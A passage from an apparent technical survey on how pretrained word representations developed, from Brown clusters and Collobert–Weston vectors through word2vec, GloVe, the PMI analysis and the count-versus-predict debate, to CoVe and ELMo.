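| Collobert and Weston vectors, 50 numbers | 94.10 | 87.93 | 75.74 |
| Brown clusters | 94.11 | 88.52 | 78.84 |
| Clusters and Collobert and Weston vectors | 94.35 | 89.31 | 80.13 |

Every kind of feature helped, most of all on MUC7, even though none came from that kind of text. MUC7 is also a cleaner test because its articles were not in the unlabelled data. Brown clusters and neural vectors were nearly equal on chunking, but clusters were better at finding names, by 0.6 points on Reuters and 3.1 on MUC7. Using both was better still, so each contained information the other lacked.

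Turian and colleagues traced the difference on names to rare words, which caused most of the errors. In each pass through the text, a rare word's vector got only about 143 updates, nearly all of them when the word was picked at random to replace a real one, so the vector stayed close to its starting value. The Brown algorithm, by contrast, assigns even a rare word to a definite cluster.

In the same comparison, the log-bilinear vectors, which were trained to predict the next word, did about as well as the ranking vectors. The ranking loss therefore had no clear advantage when only earlier words served as context. This doesn't test Collobert and Weston's idea of using context on both sides, because Turian and colleagues replaced the last word of each window instead of the middle one.

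Neural vectors were also sensitive to how researchers trained them. Turian and colleagues got better results with the Collobert and Weston vectors when they trained them longer and from smaller starting values, and they withdrew the negative results they had published a year earlier.

Collobert and colleagues replied that these vectors were not as good as their own, and gave three likely reasons: too little text for 269,000 different words, context on one side only, and no fine-tuning. The first reason is fair, since Turian and colleagues had about 140 words of text for each word in the vocabulary, while Collobert and colleagues had about 6,500. But the clusters came from the same small corpus and still did better, so clusters seem to need less text.

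Collobert and colleagues then made their own comparison, with clusters and vectors that both came from Wikipedia and Reuters. Each network also had some hand-made features, such as a list of names or a parse tree.

| Word features in the network | Part-of-speech accuracy | Chunking F1 | Named entity F1 | Role labelling F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brown clusters | 96.92 | 94.35 | 87.15 | 72.09 |
| Vectors, held fixed | 97.10 | 94.45 | 88.79 | 72.24 |
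| Vectors, fine-tuned | 97.29 | 94.32 | 89.59 | 76.06 |

Fixed word vectors were clearly better than clusters only for finding names. On role labelling, nearly all of the vectors' advantage came from fine-tuning, which adjusts each word's vector separately. The network could also adjust the numbers it used for each cluster, but every word in the cluster then changed in the same way.

Vectors compared less favourably with clusters when Collobert and colleagues removed the hidden layers, leaving a linear system more like those of Turian and colleagues. Clusters then scored higher on chunking (94.20 to 93.51), the two were almost equal on finding names, and vectors still did better on role labelling. Whether vectors beat clusters depended partly on the system that used them, and few researchers in the field used neural networks at the time. *Lexicon Infused Phrase Embeddings for Named Entity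 Resolution* (2014) reports that leading systems for finding names still relied on clusters, and that systems with vectors from neural language models had usually done worse. *A Review of the Neural History of Natural Language Processing* credits the 2008 paper with pioneering pretrained word vectors, but notes that they became widespread only years later.

### Only the first layer

In both papers, only the language model's table of word vectors carried over to the other tasks. Collobert and colleagues discarded the hidden layer, which had about 60,000 weights, and trained new layers for each task. The table held most of the model's weights, but only the hidden layer combined words. A word therefore entered every downstream network with the same vector wherever it occurred, and each network had to learn how words work together from its own labelled data.

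Collobert and colleagues saw this as a limit of their method. When they gave the name finder a list of 8,000 known names, its F1 rose from 88.67 to 89.59, just above the benchmark. They thought the list helped because it includes names of several words. "United" and "bicycle" are probably not names by themselves, but "United Bicycle" might be a company, and the two words' separate vectors don't indicate that the combination is a name.

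## Word2vec, and whether predicting beats counting

Collobert and colleagues spent seven weeks training word vectors on 852 million words. In 2013 Tomas Mikolov and colleagues at Google released word2vec, a program that could process more than 100 billion words in a day on one machine. It was fast because it left out most of the neural language model. Its vectors did so well on tests of word meaning that many researchers concluded that predicting words gives better vectors than counting them. Later work showed that the two approaches draw on nearly the same information and much of word2vec's lead came from tuning.

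### What word2vec leaves out

Mikolov, Corrado and colleagues (2013), in *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space*, measured how much computation a model needs by the number of weights accessed for each training word. In the Bengio model, the softmax accounts for most of this computation. A tree-structured softmax removes most of it, but the hidden layer then needs the most computation, so Mikolov and colleagues removed that layer as well.

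"Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space" proposed two models. The continuous bag-of-words model, or CBOW, averages the vectors of the four words on each side of a position and predicts the word in the middle from that average. Averaging discards the order of the context words. Skip-gram does the reverse, using the middle word to predict each of its neighbours separately. In the paper's experiments, it predicted up to ten words in each direction and sampled nearby words more often than distant ones.

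With ten context words, vectors of 100 numbers, 500 hidden units and a vocabulary of a million words, their formulas give these costs:

| Model | Weights accessed per training word |
|---|---|
| Bengio-type network, full softmax | 500,501,000 |
| Bengio-type network, tree | 511,000 |
| Skip-gram, tree | 21,000 |
| CBOW, tree | 3,000 |

On one processor, CBOW took about a day to learn vectors of 300 numbers from 783 million words, and skip-gram took three days. On a cluster training on 6 billion words of news, a Bengio-type network took 14 days with 180 processor cores to learn vectors of 100 numbers, while CBOW took two days with 140 cores to learn vectors of 1,000 numbers. *Exploiting Similarities among Languages for Machine Translation* (2013) recommends skip-gram for small text collections and CBOW for large ones.

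Neither model is trained specifically to predict the next word. CBOW predicts a hidden word from the text on both sides, which is a form of masked-word prediction. Skip-gram predicts a word's neighbours in both directions, one at a time, and its predictions do not combine into the probability of a sentence. Skip-gram was also a weak substitute for a language model. On a test of 1,040 sentences, each with a missing word and five choices, it got 48.0 per cent right, about the same as latent semantic analysis (49 per cent), while a combination of recurrent language models got 55.4 per cent. The usefulness of word2vec's vectors is therefore not direct evidence that next-word prediction produces useful representations.

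### Negative sampling

Later in 2013, Mikolov, Sutskever and colleagues, in *Distributed Representations of Words and Phrases and their Compositionality*, replaced the tree with something simpler. Every word has two vectors, one for when it is the middle word and one for when it is a context word. For each real pair of a word $w$ and a context word $c$, the program draws $k$ random context words $n_1,\dots,n_k$ and computes the loss

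$$L=-\log\sigma(w\cdot c)-\sum_{i=1}^{k}\log\sigma(-w\cdot n_i)\qquad\qquad \sigma(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

The function σ turns a dot product into the probability that a pair is real. Training raises this probability for the real pair and lowers it for the invented ones. Goldberg and Levy (2014) wrote *word2vec Explained*, a note on this formula, because they found the original description "somewhat cryptic".

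Suppose "coffee" occurs next to "black", the program draws "piano" as its one random word, and the step size is 0.1. If "coffee" starts at (1, 0), "black" at (0, 1) and "piano" at (0, −1), both dot products are zero and both probabilities are 0.5. The update to "coffee" is

$$0.1\times\bigl[(1-0.5)\,(0,1)-0.5\,(0,-1)\bigr]=(0,\,0.1)$$

The two context vectors move as well:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
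| coffee | (1, 0) | (1, 0.1) |
| black, as context | (0, 1) | (0.05, 1) |
| piano, as context | (0, −1) | (−0.05, −1) |
| Probability that coffee–black is real | 0.50 | 0.54 |
| Probability that coffee–piano is real | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Loss | 1.39 | 1.24 |

As in the Bengio model, words that share contexts end up with similar vectors. Mikolov and colleagues note that word2vec's loss resembles Collobert and Weston's ranking loss, but word2vec's never reaches zero, so training keeps adjusting the vectors by smaller and smaller amounts.

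Two further choices later turned out to matter. The program draws random words in proportion to their frequency raised to the power 3/4, so a word 16 times as frequent as another comes up only 8 times as often. It also skips most occurrences of very common words. If a word makes up 1 per cent of the text, the program keeps only about 3 per cent of its occurrences.

### King − man + woman

Mikolov and colleagues tested their vectors on 19,544 analogy questions, 8,869 about meaning and 10,675 about grammar. For the question "man is to woman as king is to what?", the program computes

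$$\text{king}-\text{man}+\text{woman}$$

and returns the word whose vector has the highest cosine with the result, which means the vector that points in the most similar direction. The answer counts only if it is exactly "queen". The method works if the step from "man" to "woman" is the same as the step from "king" to "queen".

When they trained four models on the same 320 million words, with vectors of 640 numbers, the percentages of correct answers were:

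| Model | Meaning | Grammar |
|---|---|---|
| Recurrent language model | 9 | 36 |
| Bengio-type network | 23 | 53 |
| CBOW | 24 | 64 |
| Skip-gram | 55 | 59 |

Dropping the hidden layer did not reduce accuracy on this test. Skip-gram, trained on 6 billion words with 1,000 numbers per word, got 65.6 per cent of all the questions right. Collobert and Weston's released vectors got 11.0 per cent, but they had only 50 numbers per word and were trained on 660 million words. A Bengio-type network, also with 50 numbers per word but trained on 6 billion words, got 43.2 per cent, so the amount of text probably explains much of the difference.

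Trained on a billion words of news, negative sampling with five random words per pair scored 59 per cent, against 47 per cent for the tree, with about the same training time. Skipping common words then cut that time from 38 minutes to 14 without lowering the score.

The search for the nearest word excludes the three words in the question. When Linzen (2016), in *Issues in evaluating semantic spaces using word analogies*, included them, the nearest word was the third word of the question in 93 per cent of cases and the second word in another 5 per cent. In the example above, the program would usually have returned "king", because the step from "man" to "woman" is generally too short to bring the result closer to another word.

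Excluding those words is reasonable, since a person would not answer "king" either, but it means that "queen" may be chosen merely because it is the next-closest word. Linzen measured this with a method that ignores "man" and "woman" and returns the nearest neighbour of "king". It got about 24 per cent of the questions right, compared with 60 per cent for the full arithmetic. For plurals it got 70 per cent, and even subtracting the step instead of adding it got 45 per cent. The plural questions therefore mostly test whether "bananas" lies close to "banana".

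Reversing the questions also changed the scores, although the step has the same length in both directions. Accuracy on American cities and their states fell from 69 to 17 per cent. The arithmetic beat the simpler methods in every category, so it picks up real regularities, but the steps are less consistent than the headline scores suggest. Chen, Peterson and Griffiths (2017), in *Evaluating vector-space models of analogy*, compared the method with people's judgements and found that it fits some kinds of relation much better than others.

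### The counts behind the vectors

Levy and Goldberg (2014), in *Neural Word Embedding as Implicit Matrix Factorization*, worked out what skip-gram with negative sampling is aiming at. The answer involves pointwise mutual information, or PMI, which compares how often two words occur together with how often they would do so by chance:

$$\mathrm{PMI}(w,c)=\log\frac{P(w,c)}{P(w)\,P(c)}=\log\frac{\#(w,c)\;|D|}{\#(w)\;\#(c)}$$

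Here # stands for a count and $|D|$ for the total number of word–context pairs in the corpus. PMI is zero for words that co-occur exactly as often as they would by chance. The mutual information that Brown and colleagues used to form word classes is the average PMI of neighbouring classes.

Take one pair, $w$ and $c$, and call its dot product $x$. The pair occurs $R=\#(w,c)$ times in the text. The program also invents it about $F=k\,\#(w)\,\#(c)/|D|$ times, if it draws random words by their plain frequency. Over the whole corpus, the part of the objective that involves this pair is

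$$R\log\sigma(x)+F\log\sigma(-x)$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives $R\,\sigma(-x)=F\,\sigma(x)$. Because $\sigma(x)/\sigma(-x)=e^x$, the best value satisfies $e^x=R/F$, and so

$$w\cdot c=\log\frac{R}{F}=\mathrm{PMI}(w,c)-\log k$$

A made-up corpus with 100 pairs shows the formula at work. "Coffee" occurs 40 times and "piano" 60 times, while the context "black" occurs 40 times and "played" 60 times. With $k=5$:

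| Pair | Count | PMI | PMI − log 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| coffee, black | 30 | 0.63 | −0.98 |
| coffee, played | 10 | −0.88 | −2.48 |
| piano, black | 10 | −0.88 | −2.48 |
| piano, played | 50 | 0.33 | −1.28 |

The pair "coffee" and "black" occurs 30 times in the text, and the program generates it another 5 × 40 × 40/100 = 80 times as a false example. The best estimate of the probability that such a pair is real is therefore 30/110, or 0.27, which corresponds to a dot product of −0.98 because σ(−0.98) = 0.27. The total loss on this pair is 64.5 at that dot product, compared with 76.2 at 0 and 74.0 at −2. Two numbers per word are enough to give the best dot product for all four pairings of "coffee" and "piano" with "black" and "played". If "black" is (1, 0) and "played" is (0, 1), then "coffee" is (−0.98, −2.48) and "piano" is (−2.48, −1.28).

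The derivation makes several assumptions:

- The vectors have enough dimensions for training to set every dot product independently. Levy and Goldberg's vocabulary had 189,533 words, and vectors of a few hundred numbers cannot do this.
- The program draws random words by plain frequency. With the 3/4 power, a smoothed frequency replaces $P(c)$ in the formula.
- Every pair occurs at least once. An unseen pair has a PMI of minus infinity, which no finite vectors can reach.
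- Training finds the optimum.

Levy and Goldberg measured how far skip-gram's vectors fall short of the optimal objective. With 1,000 numbers per word, the gap was 6 to 7.4 per cent, and with 100 numbers and $k=5$ it was 39 per cent. A table of shifted PMI values, with the negative ones set to zero, came within 0.0001 per cent of the optimum, yet skip-gram did much better on one set of grammatical analogies, scoring 62.7 per cent to the table's 46.6. The formula therefore describes the optimum, but the way skip-gram departs from it also affects the vectors. Levy and Goldberg suggest that skip-gram benefits from allowing larger errors on rare pairs than on frequent ones.

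The formula also explains when the analogy arithmetic should work. Subtracting two word vectors cancels both $\log k$ and the frequency of the context word:

$$(\text{king}-\text{man})\cdot c=\log\frac{P(c\mid\text{king})}{P(c\mid\text{man})}$$

If "throne" is 50 times as probable near "king" as near "man", it should also be 50 times as probable near "queen" as near "woman". When this holds for every context word, the vector offset from "man" to "king" is identical to the offset from "woman" to "queen".

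### Count or predict?

Baroni, Dinu and Kruszewski (2014), in *Don't count, predict!*, ran the first systematic comparison. They built 36 sets of vectors from counts and 48 with CBOW, all from the same 2.8 billion tokens. They had hoped to show that word2vec was overrated, but found the opposite. The table gives the best score of each kind on some of their 14 measures:

| Test | Counts | CBOW |
|---|---|---|
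| Matching people's similarity ratings (WordSim353) | 62 | 75 |
| Matching people's similarity ratings (MEN) | 72 | 80 |
| Choosing synonyms | 76 | 91 |
| Sorting nouns into categories | 66 | 75 |
| Judging which nouns suit a verb | 41 | 41 |
| Analogies | 49 | 68 |

CBOW scored higher than the count vectors on 13 measures and tied on one. It was also less sensitive to its settings, since the worst CBOW vectors scored 68 on MEN and the worst count vectors scored 21. Training a network to predict did not guarantee good scores, however, as the Collobert and Weston vectors scored only 48 on WordSim353 and 11 on analogies.

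The same year, Pennington, Socher and Manning, in *GloVe*, reported that a method working directly from counts could beat word2vec. They began with ratios of probabilities. In 6 billion tokens, "solid" was 8.9 times as probable near "ice" as near "steam", and "gas" was only 0.085 times as probable. "Water" and "fashion" had ratios close to one, because "water" goes with both words and "fashion" with neither. To make differences between vectors encode such ratios, GloVe fits dot products to the logarithm of each co-occurrence count $X_{ij}$:

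$$J=\sum_{i,j}f(X_{ij})\,\bigl(w_i\cdot c_j+b_i+b'_j-\log X_{ij}\bigr)^2$$

The terms $b_i$ and $b'_j$ account for how common the two words are. The weight $f(X)$ is $(X/100)^{3/4}$ for counts below 100 and 1 otherwise, so a pair seen once gets about 3 per cent of the weight of a pair seen 100 times, and a pair that never occurs gets none.

Trained on the same 6 billion tokens with 300 numbers per word, GloVe got 71.7 per cent of the analogies right, skip-gram 69.1 and CBOW 65.7. GloVe reached 75.0 per cent on 42 billion tokens. Singular value decomposition of the logarithms of the counts fell from 60.1 per cent on the smaller corpus to 49.2 on the larger one, which Pennington and colleagues took as evidence that a count-based method needs to weight the cells of its count matrix.

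Levy, Goldberg and Dagan (2015), in *Improving Distributional Similarity with Lessons Learned from Word Embeddings*, argued that both comparisons had confused the effects of the methods with the effects of their settings. Word2vec came with several tricks, including the 3/4 power and the skipping of common words, that could be applied to counts just as well. They built 672 sets of vectors from the same 1.5-billion-token copy of Wikipedia, trying such tricks on every method that allowed them. To avoid tuning on the test questions, they chose the settings on one half of each test and scored the vectors on the other half. The table shows the results with a context of two words on each side. The similarity columns average their six similarity tests, where 1 would be perfect agreement with people's rankings.

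| Method | Similarity, plain settings | Similarity, tuned | Mikolov's analogies, tuned | Grammatical analogies, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Table of positive PMI values | 0.553 | 0.611 | 67.7% | 53.5% |
| The same table, compressed by singular value decomposition | 0.612 | 0.633 | 59.1% | 46.8% |
| Skip-gram | 0.585 | 0.630 | 68.9% | 64.4% |
| GloVe | 0.532 | 0.573 | 66.6% | 59.1% |

Tuning the PMI table raised its similarity score by 0.058, about as much as the gap between the best and worst tuned methods. After tuning, counts and skip-gram scored equally well on similarity and almost equally well on Mikolov's analogies. Skip-gram kept a clear lead only on the grammatical analogies.

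Levy and colleagues attributed the result of Baroni and colleagues mainly to two causes. Baroni and colleagues had used word2vec's recommended settings for the CBOW vectors but had not applied the equivalent settings to the count vectors. They had also compressed their counts in the standard way, which multiplies each component by its strength, as latent semantic analysis does. Leaving out that multiplication raised the average similarity score from 0.551 to 0.612.

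Skip-gram beat GloVe on every test when both used the same text and the same tricks. One of these tricks, adding each word's two vectors together, had been used in GloVe but can also help skip-gram. On three of the six similarity tests, trying more settings helped more than using seven times as much text.

The 2015 study provides the strongest evidence of the three because it varied the settings and the method separately. Its results fit the PMI formula, which implies that skip-gram and a PMI table have access to the same information. Skip-gram was still the fastest to train and used by far the least memory.

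### What the models learn, and in what order

The PMI formula describes where training would ideally end if word vectors had unlimited dimensions. Karkada and colleagues (2025) derived exact equations for the training of simplified models that behave much like word2vec. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (2026) reports that such models learn the strongest eigenmodes of a normalised co-occurrence table whose values are close to PMI. An eigenmode is a pattern that assigns one number to every word, and the table is a sum of these patterns, weighted by strength. A model with vectors of $d$ numbers retains the $d$ strongest patterns.

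An idealised case shows why strong patterns come first. Suppose training fits the dot products to the table by squared error, starting from tiny vectors that line up with the patterns. If $\lambda$ is the strength of a pattern in the table and $a$ its current strength in the vectors, then

$$\frac{da}{dt}=2a(\lambda-a)$$

Growth is slow at first because $a$ is small, and its rate depends on $\lambda$. If $a$ starts at 0.0001, a pattern of strength 4 is half learned at time 1.3, and a pattern of strength 1 at time 4.6. At time 1.3 the weaker pattern has reached only 0.14 per cent of its final strength, so the vectors acquire patterns in steps.

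This order depends on the loss. *Geometry of Semantics in Next-Token Prediction* (2025) applies similar equations to models that predict the next token, and finds that models trained with a suitably weighted squared error learn all the patterns at the same time.

The strongest patterns in word co-occurrence tend to be broad. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) measures distances between words in WordNet's tree of concepts and finds that co-occurrence falls off quickly with distance. In its analysis, vectors with more dimensions add progressively finer patterns. *Symmetry in language statistics* uses the same approach to explain why language models arrange the months in a circle.

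The theory also gives a fuller account of analogies. Suppose a word's properties, such as "royal" and "female", each multiply the probability of a context word by a factor that doesn't depend on the other properties. Logarithms turn these products into sums, so the step from "man" to "woman" equals the step from "king" to "queen". Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings*, present a model that accounts for several known facts about analogies, including that they survive when researchers remove pairs such as king–queen and man–woman from the corpus. The steps must therefore come from the other words around "king" and "queen".

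Some of this may carry over to transformers, which use attention to combine information from different tokens. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) finds that average attention patterns correlate strongly with co-occurrence statistics.

### Do the tests predict transfer?

Almost all the evidence in the dispute over counting and predicting came from similarity ratings and analogies. Mikolov and colleagues expected vectors with higher analogy scores to be more useful in applications. Pennington and colleagues provide a partial check, because they also added vectors to an existing name-finding system that used 437,905 hand-designed features. The analogy score for the Collobert and Weston vectors comes from Mikolov and colleagues.

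| Vectors added | Analogies | Named entity F1, Reuters | Named entity F1, MUC7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 85.4 | 73.4 |
| Singular value decomposition of log counts | 60.1% | 84.8 | 71.5 |
| Hellinger PCA, another count-based method | 10.8% | 88.7 | 80.7 |
| Collobert and Weston | 11.0% | 87.4 | 80.2 |
| CBOW | 65.7% | 88.2 | 81.1 |
| GloVe | 71.7% | 88.3 | 82.2 |

CBOW vectors transferred well to named-entity recognition, raising F1 by 2.8 points on Reuters and 7.7 on MUC7. Their accuracy on analogies was six times that of the Collobert and Weston vectors, but their F1 was less than a point higher. Hellinger PCA did worst on analogies and best on the Reuters names. Similarity tests predicted recognition no better than analogies did. Vectors from decomposed log counts beat CBOW on four of five similarity tests, yet they made the recognizer worse than it was with no vectors.

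These comparisons are not exact. The name finder used vectors of 50 numbers, whereas most of the analogy scores and all the similarity scores came from vectors of 300. The vectors also came from different texts, and names are only one task. Still, with mismatches this large, it is unsafe to use analogy or similarity scores to infer how well vectors will transfer. One possible reason, offered by Linzen, is that a single score averages over different abilities. Vectors from a two-word window did better on verb endings (70 per cent to 44), and vectors from a ten-word window did better on cities and states (68 to 42). Downstream tasks probably differ in which of these abilities they need.

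### What a word vector cannot pass on

Some of word2vec's limits follow from the counts themselves. Like earlier methods, it gives a word such as "bank" a single vector that merges all its senses. It also gives opposites similar vectors. "Hot" and "cold" both occur near "water", "weather" and "drink", so their rows of counts look alike and their vectors lie close together. "Good" and "bad" both occur near "film", which is a problem for a program that has to tell favourable reviews from unfavourable ones. Fine-tuning on labelled data can separate the vectors of such words, but only if the words occur in that data.

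Phrases are also difficult, as Collobert and colleagues had seen with multi-word names. Mikolov and colleagues looked for words that occur together unusually often, as in "Air Canada", and gave each phrase its own vector. After training on 33 billion words, their model reached 72 per cent accuracy on a set of analogies about phrases. This method works for common names and fixed expressions, but most combinations of words are too rare to have a vector.

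Word2vec also has no hidden layer to transfer, so its vectors, like those of Collobert and colleagues, could improve only the input layer of a downstream network.

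## From word vectors to pretrained networks, 2015 to 2018

Between 2015 and 2018, researchers extended pretraining from word vectors to the layers that combine words into phrases and sentences. In 2018, three systems built this way, ELMo, ULMFiT and GPT, set new best scores on a wide range of tasks.

### Pretraining an LSTM

Most of the early work used a recurrent network called an LSTM (long short-term memory), which Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber introduced in 1997. Elman's network recomputes its whole hidden layer at every word, so information from early words fades quickly. An LSTM also keeps a second list of numbers, the cell state $c_t$, which it can leave almost unchanged for many words:

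$$c_t=f_t\odot c_{t-1}+i_t\odot g_t\qquad\qquad h_t=o_t\odot\tanh(c_t)$$

Here $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. The network computes the proposed new content $g_t$ and the forget, input and output gates $f_t$, $i_t$ and $o_t$ from the current word and the previous hidden values $h_{t-1}$. Each gate entry lies between 0 and 1. Suppose one cell entry is −0.9 after the word "dull". If its forget gate stays at 0.99 and its input gate at 0, the entry is still −0.54 fifty words later. With a forget gate of 0.5, it would be almost zero after ten words. The hidden values $h_t$ depend on all the words so far, so they are a contextual representation, and a softmax layer can use them to predict the next word.

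LSTMs were hard to train on long documents. Dai and Le (2015), in *Semi-supervised Sequence Learning*, tried to fix this by pretraining the LSTM on either next-word prediction or sequence autoencoding, in which it reads a whole document and then has to reproduce it word by word from its final state. In both cases they copied the word vectors and the LSTM weights into a classifier and fine-tuned everything. The table gives the percentage of test documents each classifier got wrong.

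| Starting point | IMDB film reviews | Rotten Tomatoes film reviews | 20 Newsgroups topics | DBpedia topics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random weights | 13.50 | 20.3 | 18.0 | 13.64 |
| Next-word prediction | 7.64 | 21.7 | 15.3 | 1.50 |
| Sequence autoencoding | 7.24 | 20.3 | 15.6 | 2.34 |

The DBpedia networks read and predicted characters instead of words. Neither objective was better overall. Dai and Le suggest that autoencoding did better on IMDB because a language model learns only to predict the next few words. But next-word prediction did marginally better than autoencoding on the newsgroup posts, which are slightly longer on average than the IMDB reviews. The size of autoencoding's advantage on IMDB is also uncertain, because Dai and Le give the language model's error as 7.64 per cent in their table but 8.98 per cent in their text.

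The large gain on DBpedia is weak evidence that pretraining taught the network about language. Dai and Le also trained an LSTM from random weights to predict the label at every step instead of only at the end, and its error rate was 1.32 per cent. Pretraining had mainly made the network easier to optimise, and predicting the label at every step did the same.

Dai and Le's comparison on Rotten Tomatoes is more informative about transfer. Their autoencoder, pretrained on 7.9 million Amazon film reviews, had an error of 16.7 per cent, compared with 23.3 per cent for an LSTM that started with word2vec vectors from Amazon reviews. The later layers therefore seem to have carried over something useful that the word vectors lacked, although the two methods also had different objectives. *Unsupervised Pretraining for Sequence to Sequence Learning* (2016) applies the same idea to networks that turn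 one sequence into another. One language model supplies the starting weights for the half that reads the input, and a second supplies those for the half that writes the output.

### One vector for a whole sentence

In *Skip-Thought Vectors*, Kiros, Zhu and colleagues (2015) looked for a sentence vector that would suit any task. They adapted skip-gram to sentences by training a network to predict the sentences before and after a given one. An encoder, a recurrent network with simpler gates than an LSTM, turns the given sentence into a vector. Two language models then predict the neighbouring sentences word by word from this vector and the words so far. The training text was 985 million words from 11,038 novels.

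Kiros and colleagues tested the encoder on eight tasks by freezing it and training only linear models on its vectors. In one task, the model predicted how closely related people would judge two sentences to be. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.858 with the real ratings, about the same as for LSTMs trained on that task. But the vectors did not always capture who did what to whom. People rated the relatedness of "A person is performing tricks on a motorcycle" and "The performer is tricking a person on a motorcycle" at 2.6 out of 5, while the model predicted 4.4. In classifying the sentiment of film reviews, a model using the vectors was 76.5 per cent accurate, compared with 79.4 per cent for a classifier that used word counts.

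### The sentiment unit

Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017), in *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, suspected that a model trained on novels would represent reviews poorly. They trained an LSTM with 4,096 units on 82 million Amazon product reviews, which took a month on four graphics processors. It was a plain language model, except that it predicted one byte at a time (nearly always a single character in English).

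They then froze the network and trained a linear classifier on its final cell state. On the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, a set of sentences from film reviews, the classifier was right 91.8 per cent of the time, compared with 90.2 per cent for the previous best, which combined 30 models. The classifier needed only a few hundred labelled sentences to beat every earlier result.

Radford and colleagues found that the classifiers relied especially on one unit. A threshold on this unit alone classified 92.30 per cent of IMDB reviews correctly, compared with 92.88 per cent for a classifier using all 4,096 units. When they fixed the unit at a positive or negative value while the model generated text, it mostly produced reviews with the corresponding sentiment. The network therefore uses the unit when it predicts text, which a probe alone could not have established. Radford and colleagues leave open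 why sentiment ended up in a single unit, but they suggest that the network tracks sentiment because a reviewer's opinion affects the wording of the whole review and so helps predict it.

*Language Models as Agent Models* (2022) interprets the unit as a representation of what the reviewer intends to communicate, and notes that the same model made serious grammatical errors. Later networks may spread this information across more neurons. *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* (2023) describes many neurons in a small version of GPT-2 that write to a shared "sentiment direction", including one that responds to negative words after a contraction of "not".

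The features worked well mainly on text similar to the training data. On Yelp reviews of businesses, accuracy was 95.22 per cent, slightly below the 95.64 per cent of a linear classifier on n-gram counts. Increasing the number of labelled reviews ten-thousandfold had raised accuracy by little more than one percentage point. On the relatedness task, which uses descriptions of pictures and videos, the correlation was 0.792, well below that of skip-thought vectors.

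### Context vectors from translation and from language models

Researchers in computer vision already reused whole networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. In *Learned in Translation*, McCann, Bradbury and colleagues (2017) proposed machine translation as the equivalent training task for text, because a translator has to preserve everything in the sentence. They trained a network to translate English into German and kept only its encoder, two LSTM layers that read the sentence in both directions. For each word, the frozen encoder produced a context vector (CoVe) of 600 numbers, which downstream networks received alongside the word's GloVe vector. The table shows results on validation data.

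| Input to the downstream network | Sentiment, accuracy | Inference, accuracy | Question answering, F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random word vectors | 84.2 | 82.3 | 65.4 |
| GloVe | 88.4 | 87.7 | 76.0 |
| GloVe and CoVe, from 30,000 translated sentences | 89.0 | 87.3 | 76.5 |
| GloVe and CoVe, from 7 million translated sentences | 91.1 | 87.9 | 79.5 |

Word vectors account for most of the gain on all three tasks. CoVe helped more when its encoder was trained on more translated text, but translated text is much scarcer than untranslated text.

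Peters, Ammar and colleagues (2017), in *Semi-supervised sequence tagging with bidirectional language models*, took context vectors from language models, which need only plain text for training. Their name-finding system already used the word vectors of Collobert and colleagues, but they wanted it to treat "Central" differently in "A Central Bank spokesman" and "The Central African Republic". Adding the top-layer outputs of two frozen language models, one processing text forwards and the other backwards, raised the system's F1 from 90.87 to 91.93.

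Two of their control experiments help explain the gain. The forward model alone scored 91.66, so next-word prediction was enough for about three-quarters of the gain. Language models trained only on the text of the name-finding task scored 90.79, no better than using no language model, so the extra layers didn't help by themselves. The benefit probably came from the 800 million words of outside text, though the language models in this test were also smaller.

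### ELMo: mixing the layers of two language models

Peters, Neumann and colleagues (2018), in *Deep contextualized word representations*, extended this method to six tasks under the name ELMo (Embeddings from Language Models). ELMo also combines a forward and a backward language model, and training maximises the sum of their log probabilities:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{n}\Bigl[\log P(w_t\mid w_1,\dots,w_{t-1})+\log P(w_t\mid w_{t+1},\dots,w_n)\Bigr]$$

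The two models share their input and softmax layers, but each has its own two LSTM layers with 4,096 units, so neither sees the word it has to predict. Joining their outputs gives three vectors for each word. The first, $h_{t,0}$, comes from the word's spelling and ignores context, and $h_{t,1}$ and $h_{t,2}$ come from the two LSTM layers. The downstream system learns how to mix them:

$$\mathrm{ELMo}_t=\gamma\,(s_0h_{t,0}+s_1h_{t,1}+s_2h_{t,2})$$

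The weights $s_0$, $s_1$ and $s_2$ are positive and add up to one, and $\gamma$ scales the result. The mixture becomes an extra input to an existing system, while the weights of the language models stay fixed.

Peters and colleagues added ELMo to a strong system for each task. The tasks included question answering and coreference resolution. In question answering, the system finds the phrase in a Wikipedia paragraph that answers a question. In coreference resolution, it groups expressions that refer to the same thing, such as "the company" and "it".

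| Task | Best earlier single system | System without ELMo | With ELMo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question answering, F1 | 84.4 | 81.1 | 85.8 |
| Natural language inference, accuracy | 88.6 | 88.0 | 88.7 |
| Semantic role labelling, F1 | 81.7 | 81.4 | 84.6 |
| Coreference resolution, average F1 | 67.2 | 67.2 | 70.4 |
| Named entity recognition, F1 | 91.93 | 90.15 | 92.22 |
| Sentiment in five grades, accuracy | 53.7 | 51.4 | 54.7 |

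ELMo improved every system and set a new best score on every task, although it beat the previous best on inference by only 0.1 points. It helped most when labels were scarce. The role labeller with ELMo, trained on 1 per cent of the data, did about as well as the one without ELMo trained on 10 per cent.

ELMo's layers hold different information. A linear classifier identified parts of speech with 97.3 per cent accuracy from the first LSTM layer and 96.8 per cent from the second. The second layer was better for choosing the right dictionary sense of a word, with an F1 of 69.0 compared with 67.4 for the first. When ELMo was an input to the downstream system, the learned weights were highest for the first LSTM layer, most strongly in question answering and coreference resolution.

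However, learning the weights improved scores only slightly. On development data for question answering, using the top layer alone raised F1 from 80.8 to 84.7, using a plain average of the three layers raised it to 85.0, and using learned weights raised it to 85.2.

ELMo's features were also partly task-specific. For most tasks, Peters and colleagues trained the language models for one pass on the task's text, without its labels, and then froze them. On natural language inference, this lowered perplexity from 72.1 to 16.8 and raised development accuracy from 88.9 to 89.5 per cent, but it made almost no difference on sentiment.

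### ULMFiT: fine-tuning the whole language model

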